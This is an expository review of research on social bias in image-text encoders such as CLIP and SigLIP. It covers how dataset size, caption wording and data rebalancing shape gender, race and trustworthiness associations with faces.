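Researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about the effect of dataset size. Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022) compared nine models in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* and found weaker gender associations in those trained on more data. They searched FairFace for people described by words such as "smart", "friendly" and "criminal", and used MaxSkew to measure the gender imbalance among the top 1,000 results. The score was 0.292 for the model trained on 5.6 million examples, 0.206 to 0.259 for those trained on 15 million, and 0.185 to 0.233 for those trained on 400 million. But the ranges for the two larger sizes overlap, and each size came from a different source,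 so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of source.

LAION-400M and LAION-2B allow a closer comparison because their creators built both from Common Crawl with similar methods. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) reports that training on LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M raised the average probability of the label "criminal" from 0.22 to 0.65 for Black men's faces, and from 0.22 to 0.45 for Black women's.

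Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, extended this test to more encoders. They used photographs of 597 people who had stated their own race, all wearing the same grey T-shirt and with neutral expressions. The models had to choose between "human being" and seven offensive labels, including "criminal". In the larger encoder, the bigger dataset raised the probability of "criminal" by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men. In the smaller encoders, it lowered the probability by 20% for Black men and 47% for Latino men.

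The evidence for the larger encoder comes from only one training run on each dataset. The study's 14 models include several pairs of checkpoints from the same run, saved one pass through the data apart. The runs also differed in length, which Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found can itself affect associations. The checkpoint names indicate that the larger encoder processed about 32 billion examples, counting repeats, when trained on LAION-2B and about 13 billion when trained on LAION-400M. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that different labels or caption wording could easily reverse their results.

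A model can also use a label more often without linking it more strongly to one group. The larger encoder labeled 77% of Black faces and 61% of white faces criminal, a gap of 16 percentage points. One of the smaller encoders, trained on LAION-400M, labeled 66% of Black faces and 37% of white faces criminal, a gap of 29 points.

Later studies had mixed results. When Al Sahili and colleagues compared the same two LAION datasets, the skew in crime labels rose in six of eight comparisons. In 2024, Wolfe and colleagues found that models trained on larger datasets matched human first impressions of faces more closely. In 2025, Ghate and colleagues found no significant effect of dataset size, but their estimate averages over different kinds of test. Letting the effect vary between tests improved the fit of their regression, so larger datasets may strengthen some associations and weaken others.

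The choice of test photographs may explain some of the disagreement. *From Global to Local* (2025) reports that the social bias measured in CLIP depends on the data used to measure it. Hausladen and colleagues found that facial expression affects CLIP's judgements of people more than age does. Birhane and colleagues kept expression constant, but it varies in the FairFace photographs that Berg and colleagues used.

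The measures can also give conflicting results for the same change in a model. Suppose a model labels 50% of one group and 25% of another as criminal, and training on more data triples the odds of that label for everyone. The rates become 75% and 50%. Counting labels would show that the problem had grown, but the relative gap between the groups would have halved, from 1.0 to 0.5. The gap in percentage points would still be 25, and the effect size *d* would not change, because every face moved closer to the word by the same amount.

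## Why do models share human first impressions of faces?

People who see a stranger's face quickly form a first impression, the psychologists' term for a view of how trustworthy, clever or friendly the person is. First impressions are a revealing case because a photograph doesn't show whether someone keeps promises. When a model links women with nursing, the link may reflect who actually works as a nurse. A similar explanation is much less plausible for trustworthiness. *Interpretation of Appearance*, for instance, reports a largely unsuccessful attempt to predict personality from facial features. A model that ranks faces for trustworthiness as people do has therefore matched human opinion rather than the actual trustworthiness of the people pictured.

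People only partly agree in their first impressions of faces. *Face evaluation* (Todorov, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reviews two decades of research on these impressions. Two groups of people rated the same faces for trustworthiness more than ten years apart, and their average ratings correlated at 0.88. Correlations between the average ratings from 11 world regions ranged from 0.71 to 0.96. But differences between faces account for less than 10% of the meaningful variation in individual judgements, and the rest depends on who is judging.

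Both findings can be true because averaging cancels out personal taste. If shared opinion made up a tenth of the variation in single ratings, the average ratings from two groups of 30 people would still correlate at about 0.77.

### Forty-three models and 1,004 faces

The main evidence on CLIP comes from a 2024 study by Wolfe and colleagues, which covered 43 CLIP models. Nine were OpenAI's own. Other researchers had given five of them extra training on pictures of faces, and had trained the other 29 from scratch on LAION datasets of different sizes. The study took its human ratings from *Deep models of superficial face judgments* (Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues, 2022), which used an image generator to make 1,004 realistic faces. At least 30 people rated each face on each of 34 attributes, from age and hair colour to trustworthiness.

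For each face, Wolfe and colleagues took the cosine with "a photo of someone who is trustworthy" and subtracted the cosine with "a photo of someone who is devious". For attributes with no natural opposite, such as ethnicity, they subtracted the cosine with "a photo of someone" instead. They then compared the model's ranking of the faces with the human ranking using Spearman's correlation, which depends only on their order.

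The models agreed most with people on the attributes that people agreed on most with one another. Across the 34 attributes, inter-rater reliability correlated with the models' average agreement with people at 0.73 for OpenAI's models, 0.76 for the face-trained models and 0.72 for the LAION models.

The amount of training data also mattered. Twenty-seven of the LAION models cover every combination of three encoder designs, three training lengths and three datasets. Each column below averages the nine models trained on one dataset, so differences in design or training length cannot explain the differences between columns.

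| Attribute | 80 million pairs | 400 million pairs | 2 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Outdoors (a control) | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Cute | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Gay | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Attractive | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Smart | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Smug | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Trustworthy | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Liberal | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| White | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
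| Looks like you | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.13 |
| Alert | −0.14 | −0.17 | −0.29 |

In a regression on these 27 models, only reliability and dataset size predicted agreement with people. The correlation was about 0.11 higher for each 0.1 increase in an attribute's reliability, and about 0.09 higher for the largest dataset than for the smallest. The number of parameters and the length of training had no significant effect. The regression explained 42% of the variation, but it overstates how certain the effect of reliability is, because it treated 918 results as separate observations when there are only 34 reliability values.

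Wolfe and colleagues conclude that the more widely a society shares a bias, the more faithfully CLIP learns it, and that human-like impressions of traits that aren't visible in a photograph, such as trustworthiness and sexuality, emerge only with the largest dataset. The table supports the second claim for trustworthiness but not in general. With 400 million pairs, agreement about who looks smart was already at its highest, and agreement about who looks gay was already 0.41. Agreement about who looks liberal fell as the data grew.

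### The limit that human disagreement sets

The correlation with reliability has a possible explanation that involves no captions. If raters disagree, their average still contains some noise, and no model can predict noise. To a good approximation,

$$\rho_{\text{observed}}=\rho_{\text{shared}}\times\sqrt{R}$$

where *R* is the reliability of the average ratings and *ρ*<sub>shared</sub> is the model's correlation with the opinion that raters share. Suppose a model captures the shared opinion equally well for three traits, at 0.7, and their reliabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The observed correlations will be 0.66, 0.54 and 0.38. The model would seem to have learned the first trait best, although it learned all three equally well.

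This ceiling is real but too weak to explain the whole pattern. Even for a perfect model, raising the reliability from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise the observed correlation only from 0.71 to 0.95, a slope of 0.6, whereas the regression slope is 1.12. The ceiling could therefore account for at most about half of the effect over that range.

It also cannot explain why CLIP does so poorly on trustworthiness. Peterson and colleagues fitted a linear formula that predicts a face's average ratings from the numbers the image generator uses to describe it. For nearly every attribute, including trustworthiness, the formula explained more than half of the variation in ratings of faces it had not been fitted to, which corresponds to a correlation above 0.7. By comparison, the CLIP models trained on two billion pairs averaged 0.36, and the best reached 0.59.

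The formula's success also shows that the visual cues behind these judgements are available to a system trained on images alone, because the generator had learned from 70,000 photographs of faces with no captions. The formula still needed human ratings to connect those cues to the word "trustworthy". It was worst at predicting who looked typical, familiar or gay, and for "familiar" most of the shortfall came from disagreement among the raters. A system trained without captions can therefore also do better on traits that people agree about.

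Traits that people agree on may also be easier to see in a photograph, as a smile is easier to see than intelligence. Captions probably describe visible traits more consistently too, since writers can only describe what they notice. The regression measures neither visibility nor caption content, so the correlations of 0.72 to 0.76 could be explained by either one.

### Where models and people disagree

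The attributes that break the pattern are more informative about captions than those that follow it. People readily agree on whether a face is white, but the models' rankings for "white" were unrelated to the human ones. Neither low reliability nor the neutral comparison caption can explain this, because the same method gave correlations of about 0.82 for "Asian" and "Hispanic".

The way people write captions is a better explanation. Writers rarely mention that someone is white, so a model learns little about white faces from the word. In their 2024 experiment, Hausladen and colleagues compared captions with and without a racial label. CLIP scored "a photo of a person" higher than the same caption with "white" added for 51% of the synthetic white faces. It scored the unlabelled caption higher for only 1% of the Black faces and almost none of the Asian ones. If the models had learned whatever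 is easiest to see, "white" should have been among the attributes they recognized best.

"Black" and skin colour also scored lower than their reliability would predict, at 0.41 and 0.36 with the largest dataset. The faces may be part of the cause, since Peterson and colleagues found signs that their generator produced too few Black faces, and their own formula had an unusually large shortfall for that attribute.

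On "alert", the models' rankings correlated weakly and negatively with the human ones, and the correlation became somewhat more negative with more data. Limited reliability would push the correlation towards zero, not below it. The negative correlation may arise because web captions mostly use "alert" for warnings, such as weather alerts or notices about missing people, so a model with more data learns that meaning more thoroughly. Nobody has checked the captions for this.

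The comparison between humans and models is flawed for the attribute "looks like you". Human raters, about 71% of whom identified as white, judged how much each face resembled their own. The models' caption was "a photo of someone who looks like me", which has no clear meaning for a model because it has no face.

### A face that resembles a smile

According to the emotion-overgeneralisation account in psychology, people agree about who looks trustworthy because they treat a face whose resting shape resembles an emotional expression as if it revealed a lasting trait. For example, someone whose mouth turns up slightly seems approachable because they look as if they are starting to smile, while someone with low, heavy brows looks angry and so seems like a person to avoid.

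The main evidence comes from faces without any obvious expression. In *The functional basis of face evaluation*, Oosterhof and Todorov (2008) had people judge computer-generated neutral faces and worked out which changes in shape made a face seem more or less trustworthy. When they exaggerated those changes, the untrustworthy faces looked angry and the trustworthy ones looked happy. In a follow-up described in *Reverse correlating trustworthy faces in young and older adults*, participants sorted the exaggerated faces into six basic emotions and chose only "angry", "neutral" and "happy" more often than chance.

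In *Structural resemblance to emotional expressions predicts evaluation of emotionally neutral faces*, Said, Sebe and Todorov (2009) ran neutral faces through a classifier trained only to detect emotional expressions, so this step did not rely on human perception. The classifier's output showed that faces people thought had certain personality traits resembled particular expressions. According to Todorov and colleagues, seven-month-old infants also seem to respond to differences in facial trustworthiness, which suggests that people do not need to learn this response from language.

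Culture may also contribute. Xie, Flake and colleagues (2021), in *Facial Impressions Are Predicted by the Structure of Group Stereotypes*, collected ratings of 873 white, Black and East Asian faces on 14 traits from 3,619 white participants in the United States and Canada. Stereotypes about gender and race predicted how the participants' ratings of individual faces on different traits correlated. If both accounts are right, the average human rating combines responses to expression and to group membership, and a model could match it by reproducing only one of them.

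### Could a model judge trustworthiness without captions about trust?

A contrastive encoder can rank faces for trustworthiness as people do only if its image network represents the cues, such as a hint of a smile, and its text network places "trustworthy" near those cues. The image network can represent the cues without any captions about trust, but placing the word near them requires captions of some kind, because CLIP's text network learns what words mean only by matching captions to images.

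Those captions need not express an opinion about anyone's face. A dentist's website may put "friendly, trustworthy care" under a picture of smiling staff. The link could also form indirectly, as with "gang" and "prison", if captions use "trustworthy" in the same contexts as "friendly" and "friendly" often accompanies smiles. Either route would teach the model that trustworthy people smile. This would still be data transmission, but the model would have learned that pleasant words go with smiles, without anyone having written down a stereotype about which people deserve trust.

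The results by dataset size fit this explanation. Models trained on 80 million pairs already matched human ratings of happiness at 0.76, so they could detect smiles, but their trustworthiness rankings had almost no relation to the human ones. Between 400 million and 2 billion pairs, agreement on trustworthiness rose by 0.32, the largest improvement for any attribute, while agreement on happiness and on the outdoor control rose by only 0.02 each. The extra pairs likely gave the models enough examples of fairly rare words to connect them with cues they could already detect, since better vision can hardly account for such an uneven improvement. Agreement also improved in this step for "smug", another judgement that depends heavily on expression, but not for "smart".

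Comparisons with the smallest dataset are less informative. The models trained longest on it saw 34 billion examples, which means they saw each of its 80 million pairs about 425 times. This repetition may partly explain their low scores, since they also scored lower on the outdoor control.

Expression alone could explain the average agreement between models and people on trustworthiness. At two billion pairs, a model's happiness ranking would match the human one at 0.88. If human ratings of happiness and trustworthiness correlated at only 0.41, a model that used its happiness ranking as its trustworthiness ranking would still match human trustworthiness ratings at about 0.36 (0.88 × 0.41), the average that Wolfe and colleagues found. This calculation assumes that the rest of the happiness ranking is unrelated to trust. People do connect happiness with trustworthiness. *Do I trust you when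 you smile?* reports that participants rated calm faces as both happier and more trustworthy than neutral ones. Wolfe and colleagues did not hold happiness constant, so their comparison cannot show whether the models learned anything about trustworthiness beyond its association with smiling.

The relations between traits suggest that wording also contributes. When Wolfe and colleagues grouped the attributes by how similarly a CLIP model ranked the faces, "trustworthy" clustered with "smart" and "happy". In the human ratings, it clustered with "cute", and its correlation with "smart" was only 0.02. A model that links faces with flattering words in general would produce CLIP's pattern. However, Peterson and colleagues note that earlier studies found correlations as high as about 0.8 between looking competent and looking trustworthy. Their own set includes children's faces, which may explain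 part of the difference, so CLIP's grouping may be closer to how people judge adults.

Captions may also help a model organise faces as people do. *AlignFace* (2026) tested how well various models match human judgements of which faces look alike. Image-only models, such as DINO, were among the worst, while contrastive encoders trained on image-text pairs did relatively well. However, the test measured similarity, not impressions such as trustworthiness, and the models also differed in how much data they were trained on.

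### Changing one feature at a time

Hausladen and colleagues tested the role of expression directly, using 18,000 synthetic images based on 100 starting faces. Each starting face had six versions, one for each combination of two genders and three races (Asian, Black and white). The creators of the set varied the age, smile, lighting and head position of each version separately, and nine people checked each image to confirm that the edits had worked. Separate edits remove a problem with ordinary photographs, where a model might rate young people as warmer only because they smile more often.

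The captions used words from psychological theories of how people judge others, such as "trustworthy" and "friendly" for warmth, "intelligent" and "skilled" for competence, and "wealthy" and "confident" for power. The researchers repeatedly picked two images that differed in one feature and measured how much the match with these words changed, after subtracting the match with a neutral caption.

Differences between individual faces of the same race and gender had the largest effect. Smiling changed the match more than age did, and lighting changed it about as much as age. These comparisons depend on how much each feature varied, and the change from a frown to a broad smile is large. But they show that a test of age or race that doesn't control for expression can easily measure the effect of expression instead.

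When lighting or head position changed, a face's matches with all the words mostly rose or fell together. Across lighting conditions, the matches for positive words and their opposites had an average correlation of 0.93. Changes in expression instead affected which kind of word matched, and faces moved closer to positive words overall as they changed from a frown to a smile. This pattern was clearest for words about power, such as "powerful" and "powerless", whose matches had a correlation of −0.99. For words such as "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy", the correlation was −0.54, which could be due to chance because there were only ten levels of smiling.

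The result for power fits human impressions poorly. In the ratings that Peterson and colleagues collected, faces that looked more dominant tended to look less trustworthy, with a correlation of −0.81. But CLIP matched smiling faces more closely with words for both warmth and power. It may have learned to associate smiling portraits with flattering words of every kind, a pattern that could easily come from advertising and company websites.

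The effects of expression also varied by race and gender. With more smiling, CLIP associated men less with words such as "dishonest" and "threatening", but associated Asian and Black women more with them. Black women had the weakest match with competence of any group when frowning most strongly, and the strongest when smiling most broadly. A rule that smiles mean trust would treat every group alike, so the model must also have learned something about race and gender. The experiment shows what changes CLIP's associations, but not which training pairs are responsible. It also covers only one small version of OpenAI's 2021 model.

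### Why do newer models overrate attractiveness?

Multimodal language models share some human impressions of faces, but they rated faces as more attractive than people did in a 2026 comparison by Grandas and colleagues. On a scale from 1 ("much less attractive than average") to 7 ("much more attractive than average"), the average human rating of the 102 faces was 3.02. The average was 4.41 for GPT-5.3, 4.53 for Claude Sonnet 4, 4.69 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.21 for Grok 4.20. No model gave any face the lowest rating.

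The models came much closer to people in how they ranked the faces. Rankings from three of the models correlated at about 0.75 with the average human ranking, and Grok's correlated at 0.58. A typical person's ranking correlated at 0.59 with the average of everyone else's. This comparison favours the models, because Grandas and colleagues averaged 6 to 41 ratings per face from each model but had only one from each person.

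The models "overrated" the faces only relative to these human raters. People rated the faces almost a full point below the scale's midpoint of 4, and every model except Grok gave ratings closer to the midpoint. If the midpoint stands for an average face, the human raters may have been harsh, or the faces may have been less attractive than most.

Captions may teach models to rate faces generously, because people who publish a portrait often call its subject beautiful and seldom call anyone ugly. Grandas and colleagues suggest that ratings may also be high because evenly lit studio portraits look good compared with the many casual pictures on the web. But they also describe web data as dominated by stock and celebrity images, and comparison with celebrities should lower the ratings.

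Post-training is a better explanation for the differences between groups. People rated men 0.65 points lower than women, while the models rated them only 0.1 to 0.2 points lower. Relative to white faces, the models rated Black faces 0.34 to 0.44 points higher than people did, although the set contained only about 13 Black faces. Web captions should have widened the gender gap, since the LAION-400M audit found beauty among the topics most closely tied to women. The models' narrower range of ratings probably doesn't explain the smaller gaps, because it should have weakened the effect of age too, and three of the four models lowered their ratings with age as much as people did, by about 0.04 points per year. This pattern fits post-training, because developers have more reason to train models out of judging people by gender or race than out of finding younger faces attractive.

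Models also rate generously in tasks without faces. Grandas and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models that assessed research papers never gave the lowest score. Preference training rewards answers that people like, and people seldom like harsh ones. In early trials, some models refused to rate attractiveness on the grounds that such ratings are harmful, until the researchers added an instruction to reply only with a number. The same reluctance may have made low scores less likely.

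However, another 2024 study found that five websites specialising in attractiveness ratings also gave higher scores than human experts. Those sites may have commercial reasons to flatter users, but their results show that generous ratings are not limited to general-purpose chatbots.

The way researchers collect ratings may also contribute. Hallmen (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, argues that taking ratings of facial emotion from a model's written answers can understate its agreement with experts. Grandas and colleagues likewise asked for one written number. A model might treat both 2 and 5 as plausible but write 5 nearly every time, which would raise its average and narrow its range without any change in how it interprets the face.

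## What happens when the training data are deliberately changed?

Retraining can show what a model would have learned from different data, which correlations between captions and associations cannot. Researchers train a model on a set of image-text pairs, change one feature of the pairs, and train a second model of the same design in the same way. If the second model has a weaker association, the change in the pairs caused the difference, apart from chance variation between training runs and any side effects of the change. Comparing CLIP with OpenCLIP provides weaker evidence because their datasets differ in many uncontrolled ways.

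### Rebalancing WebLI

In the main experiment of this kind, published in 2024, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained more than 150 models, and each CLIP model processed one billion English-language image-text pairs from WebLI. They trained some models on the data as Google had collected them and others on a rebalanced version. They repeated each set-up with three random seeds and varied the size of the encoders and the length of the embeddings.

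Rebalancing the training data requires labels for gender and occupation. The researchers labeled the pictures with an image classifier and the captions by searching for certain words. Both methods miss things. For example, the classifier assigned the label "woman" and no occupation to a picture whose caption described a male doctor asleep on a couch. The researchers therefore kept both sets of labels and removed the correlation between gender and occupation for every combination of picture and caption labels.

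Their algorithm gives each pair a weight *q* between 0 and 1, which is the chance of keeping it. It looks for weights that satisfy two conditions:

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)]\bigr|\le\epsilon_R,\qquad \bigl|\mathbb{E}[q\,(s_k-\pi_k)\,y_r]\bigr|\le\epsilon_D$$

*s* is 1 if the pair shows group *k*, *π* is the target share for that group, *y* is 1 if the pair involves occupation *r*, and the two values of *ε* are small tolerances. The first condition brings each group to its target share in the whole dataset, and the second does the same within each occupation. In the invented dataset with 60 male and 10 female pilots, the algorithm would do this mainly by dropping male pilots. The algorithm kept about 90% of WebLI.

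One rebalanced version removed only the correlation between gender and occupation. The other also removed the correlations between gender and 42 possible proxies, such as handcuffs, helmets and sewing.

To measure association, the researchers gave the model a picture and two possible captions, one naming an occupation and one empty. For each occupation, they compared the average probability the model gave it for pictures of men and for pictures of women, then averaged the absolute gaps across occupations. To measure representation, they had the model choose between "man" and "woman" for 8,000 ImageNet pictures. Few of these pictures show people, so a model should favor neither word overall.

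Rebalancing reduced both representation bias and association bias. Adding the proxies reduced representation bias further, especially in models with long embeddings and long training, but it made association bias worse. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues think the extra conditions competed with the original ones, so the algorithm could not satisfy them all, but they did not test this directly.

The original and rebalanced models recognised gender about equally well, so rebalancing did not remove gender associations by making the model unable to tell men from women.

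### Early and late exposure

Some models switched from one version of WebLI to the other after 10% or 90% of their training.

Representation, meaning whether the model preferred "man" or "woman" for unrelated pictures, depended largely on the data used in the second stage of training, even when that stage was only a tenth of the total. Association instead rose or fell gradually with the total time spent on rebalanced data, and it made little difference whether those data came first or last.

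This may be because the preference between "man" and "woman" depends on the embeddings of just two captions. A small shift in either embedding changes the result for every picture, and brief training can cause such a shift. Associations with occupations depend on many captions and on similarities between pictures, so they may take longer to form and undo.

The gradual change is evidence that models learn these associations from their training data. If the associations came from the encoder's design or the test photographs, it should not matter how long a model trains on rebalanced data. The gradual change also means that a short correction at the end of training will do little to change the associations. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend using balanced data from the start.

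### How much of the association disappeared?

The clearest figures come from two SigLIP models. Each processed ten billion examples from a part of WebLI that other models had filtered for a good match between image and text. One trained on these data unchanged and the other on a version rebalanced for gender, occupation and the proxies.

In this test, the model received a random picture of a man and a random picture of a woman and had to choose which one showed, for example, a nurse. The score is the difference between how often it chose the man and how often it chose the woman. The table gives the score for the occupation with the largest difference.

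| Test photographs | Original data | Rebalanced data | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 | 23% |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 | 12% |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 | 28% |

FairFace and UTKFace contain faces, while MIAP shows people in everyday scenes. A score of 38.8 means the model chose one gender about 69% of the time, and 29.9 means about 65%. If the model's scores for men and women follow bell curves of equal width, the gap between their averages fell from about 0.72 to 0.54 standard deviations. Both this gap and the forced-choice score fell by roughly a quarter, so the forced-choice score does not greatly understate the change.

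The figures come from one model per condition, with no estimate of variation between runs. Chance could explain part of the 4.5-point fall on UTKFace in particular. The CLIP experiments, which used several seeds, make it unlikely that chance explains the whole effect.

As a side effect, rebalancing removed pairs that showed people, and an object detector found about 25% fewer adults in the rebalanced data. A model trained on fewer images of people might learn less about them, including stereotypes. To explain a change in accuracy, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained models on data from which they had randomly removed pairs showing people. These models got better at classifying objects and worse at matching images with captions, just as the rebalanced CLIP models had. The researchers do not report whether these models also had weaker associations, so the experiment does not show whether reducing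 the number of people in the data is enough to weaken those associations.

The SigLIP model trained on rebalanced data learned at least as much overall as the original. It found the right caption for a COCO photograph among its top five choices 87.1% of the time, compared with 86.0% for the original. About 40% of COCO images have captions that mention people.

### Why did so much remain?

Between 72% and 88% of the measured gap remained after the rebalancing. This share could still have come from the image-caption pairs, because the rebalancing was imperfect in several ways.

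Errors in the labels could account for a large part of it. Suppose 10% of the people in the pilot example are labelled with the wrong gender. Of the 60 men and 10 women who are pilots, 55 will be labelled as men (54 men and one woman) and 15 as women (nine women and six men). To balance them, the algorithm keeps all 15 labelled women and 15 of the 55 labelled men. The dataset is now balanced according to its labels, but it contains about 21 male pilots and nine female ones. The gap in an ideal encoder's scores would fall from 1.79 to about 0.8, so nearly half of the association would remain.

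Failing to detect an occupation would have a similar effect. If a caption says "captain" and the classifier does not recognise the cockpit, the algorithm does not count the person as a pilot, and such pairs stay as unbalanced as before. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues do not report how often their labels were wrong, so the size of these effects in WebLI is unknown.

Proxies could explain some of the remainder too, because a list of 42 objects leaves out most of the ways pictures of men and women differ, such as pose, hairstyle and the kind of photograph. According to the researchers' causal analysis, balancing every proxy would close this indirect route, but balancing some of them might not help and can even make the model's predictions depend more on gender.

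The SigLIP data included the proxies, and in the CLIP experiments adding proxies made the association results worse. Rebalancing gender and occupation alone might therefore have achieved more than the table shows.

Measuring the gap only in the worst occupation also makes the reductions hard to interpret, because this maximum can understate or exaggerate the overall effect of rebalancing. If two occupations had gaps of 39 and 30 percentage points, and rebalancing removed the first but left the second unchanged, the maximum would fall by 23% and the average by 57%. But if there were 20 occupations and rebalancing reduced only the worst gap, the average would hardly change. Random error is a smaller concern. Even with 1,000 choices per occupation, chance would typically produce a gap of about three percentage points, far less than the gaps that remained.

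SigLIP, like CLIP, learns only from image-text pairs, so a source outside those pairs is the least likely explanation for most of the remainder. Training can amplify what is in the pairs, and features of the test photographs can add to the measured gap, particularly in the everyday scenes of MIAP. But the plain faces in FairFace and UTKFace produced larger scores than those scenes did, so the context in the photographs is unlikely to be the main cause.

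The reductions of 12% to 28% therefore measure only how much of the association disappeared when the researchers removed the part that their labels could detect. The training pairs' full contribution is probably larger, unless the smaller number of people caused the reductions.

### Taking gender and names out of captions

Rewriting captions keeps pictures of people in the training data. In a small follow-up, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues replaced words such as "female" and "gentlemen" with "person" and "people", which had little effect on the model's accuracy. They left the effect on the model's associations for future work.

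Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*, had already tested a version of this idea. They took three vision-language models, LXMERT, ALBEF and BLIP, and trained each for one more pass through a set of captioned images. They replaced captions with gender-neutral versions, changing "a woman walking her dog" to "a person walking their dog", and raised the probability of replacement from 15% to 100% during the pass. For comparison, they gave the original models the same extra training with unaltered captions.

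They then hid the gendered words in captions and had LXMERT and ALBEF fill them in from the picture and the remaining text. After the neutral training, one version of LXMERT chose a neutral word about 37% of the time, up from about 20%. The researchers also measured bias amplification, which here compares how strongly the surrounding words affected the predicted gender with the association in the data. A score below zero means that the model understated the association. LXMERT's scores were below zero before the neutral training, at about −0.06 in one case, and within 0.007 of zero afterwards, so it reproduced the association in the captions more faithfully. ALBEF's scores moved further below zero in three of four comparisons.

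These results give little evidence about whether the models stopped linking women with particular activities. The test counted a neutral word as correct for any picture, so a model could improve its score just by writing "person" when its confidence was low.

Replacing gendered words with neutral ones also preserves the most important association, which is between words and pictures. If a picture of a woman at a stove has the caption "a person cooking", the word "cooking" is still paired with a picture of a woman. A contrastive encoder trained on many such pairs would still match "cooking" more closely with pictures of women. Neutral captions should mainly weaken associations between words, such as "woman" and "cooking". To weaken associations between words and pictures, developers need to change which people appear with which captions.

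Another limitation is that Cabello and colleagues changed the captions only after the models had finished their original training, and the WebLI experiment suggests that a late change has a limited effect on associations. When they then trained the models for specific tasks, they found no consistent effect on gender bias in the answers. However, differences in accuracy between gender groups shrank for most models on one question-answering test and on image search. They ran most of these comparisons only once.

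In a less direct example, Changpinyo and colleagues replaced people's names in Conceptual 12M's captions with the placeholder "person" to protect privacy. The replacement affected about 25% of the captions and made "person" a far more common word in the dataset. The researchers examined the contexts of words for gender, age, race and ethnicity and found no large biases, but they did not test how the replacement affected a model's associations.

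Ghate and colleagues suspect that the names missing from captions weakened the models' associations. This is plausible for tests that use names to represent groups, since a model that has rarely seen "Emily" or "Lakisha" cannot have learned much about either. It is a weaker explanation for results with photographs of faces, because a photograph of a female nurse still shows a woman after her name is removed from the caption.

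Replacing names in captions can add information about occupations. According to Changpinyo and colleagues, the creators of the earlier Conceptual Captions dataset, which has 3.3 million image-caption pairs, replaced both "Harrison Ford" and "Calista Flockhart" with "actor". A caption that had only named someone now stated that person's job, so a model could learn from it what people with that job look like.

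### Changing the people in the pictures

Researchers can also edit the pictures so that every caption appears equally often with men and women. In *Pinpoint Counterfactuals*, Sirotkin, Escudero-Viñolo and colleagues (2024) did this with the part of Conceptual Captions that was still available online. They found people in 606,041 images and used an image generator to make two versions of each, one with a man and one with a woman. The generator repainted only visible skin, such as the face and hands, and left the hair, clothing and background unchanged. The researchers also changed the captions to match, for example from "actress" to "actor".

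The researchers trained CLIP from scratch on the original data and on versions in which edited images replaced half or all of the pictures of people. This design could have strongly tested whether the model learns social associations from its training data, but the only result they report for these models is accuracy on ImageNet, which improved.

Their results on gender come from a CLIP model pretrained on LAION-2B, which they trained further on ten mixtures of real and edited images. They measured how often the model recognised men and women in the same occupation. This tests for equal accuracy, but associations can affect the result, because a model that links nursing with women may fail to recognise male nurses. The original model had gaps of more than seven percentage points for some occupations, including nurse and dancer. Further training on real images of both genders increased the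 total gap. Several mixtures with edited images reduced it, but the one that combined all the real and edited images did not.

The most revealing comparison is between two mixtures that contained only edited pictures. In one, the generator changed every person's gender, giving men the hair and clothes of women and women those of men. In the other, it repainted each person without changing their gender.

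| Training after LAION-2B | Men recognised as men | Women recognised as women |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 98.4% |
| Repainted, same gender | 95.7% | 99.1% |
| Repainted, opposite gender | 29.5% | 98.3% |

Repainting alone did little harm, so flaws in the edited images cannot explain why the last model failed to recognise most men. That model had probably learned from the altered pairs that masculine hair and clothing go with the word "woman". Sirotkin and colleagues likewise suggest that CLIP may recognise gender mostly from clothing and context. Reversing a link in the pairs changed the model's judgements, at least about men, which supports the view that models learn these associations from their training data.

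It also casts doubt on that model's apparent success with occupations. The gender gaps for doctors, nurses and patients almost disappeared, but the model is not fair in any useful sense because it mistakes most men for women. The mixtures also show why retouching faces does not fully separate gender from occupation. If most pictures of nurses originally showed women, most of the edited nurses will still have women's hair and clothes, whatever their faces look like.

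### What happened in SigLIP 2?

Google later applied the WebLI rebalancing method to models it released for general use. Tschannen and colleagues report using it for SigLIP 2 in 2025 to balance the representation of men and women and to weaken the association between gender and occupation.

The SigLIP 2 paper reports a result only for representation. With random objects, one of the larger original SigLIP models preferred "man" to "woman" about 85.5% of the time, or 35.5 percentage points above an even split. The SigLIP 2 model of the same size and image resolution was 7.3 points above an even split. The paper gives no corresponding figure for occupations, although the earlier experiments had shown that associations are harder to remove.

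The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rebalancing, because SigLIP 2 also has new training objectives and 10% of its pairs come from web pages in languages other than English. The mix of languages alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since an earlier multilingual version of SigLIP had an excess of 37.3 points, while a SigLIP 2 model of the same size had 7.2.

The improvement was smaller in the smallest SigLIP 2 models, whose excess was 17 to 20 points. Size had made little difference in the original SigLIP, but Tschannen and colleagues trained these small models for an extra final stage, in which a larger model helped select the examples. If that selection favoured pictures of men, it could have undone part of the rebalancing, because representation depends heavily on the last data a model sees. Tschannen and colleagues did not test this.

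### Links between cameras and topics

Experiments on gender all depend on uncertain labels. Camera settings don't have this problem, because many image files record them. The settings also leave faint traces in the picture itself, which people seldom notice but a model can detect.

*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, August 2026) reported an experiment with images from Re-LAION-2B, a revised version of LAION-2B. About 40 million of its images still had camera information attached. The researchers sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and found that camera settings varied with topic. Pictures of football, for instance, tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

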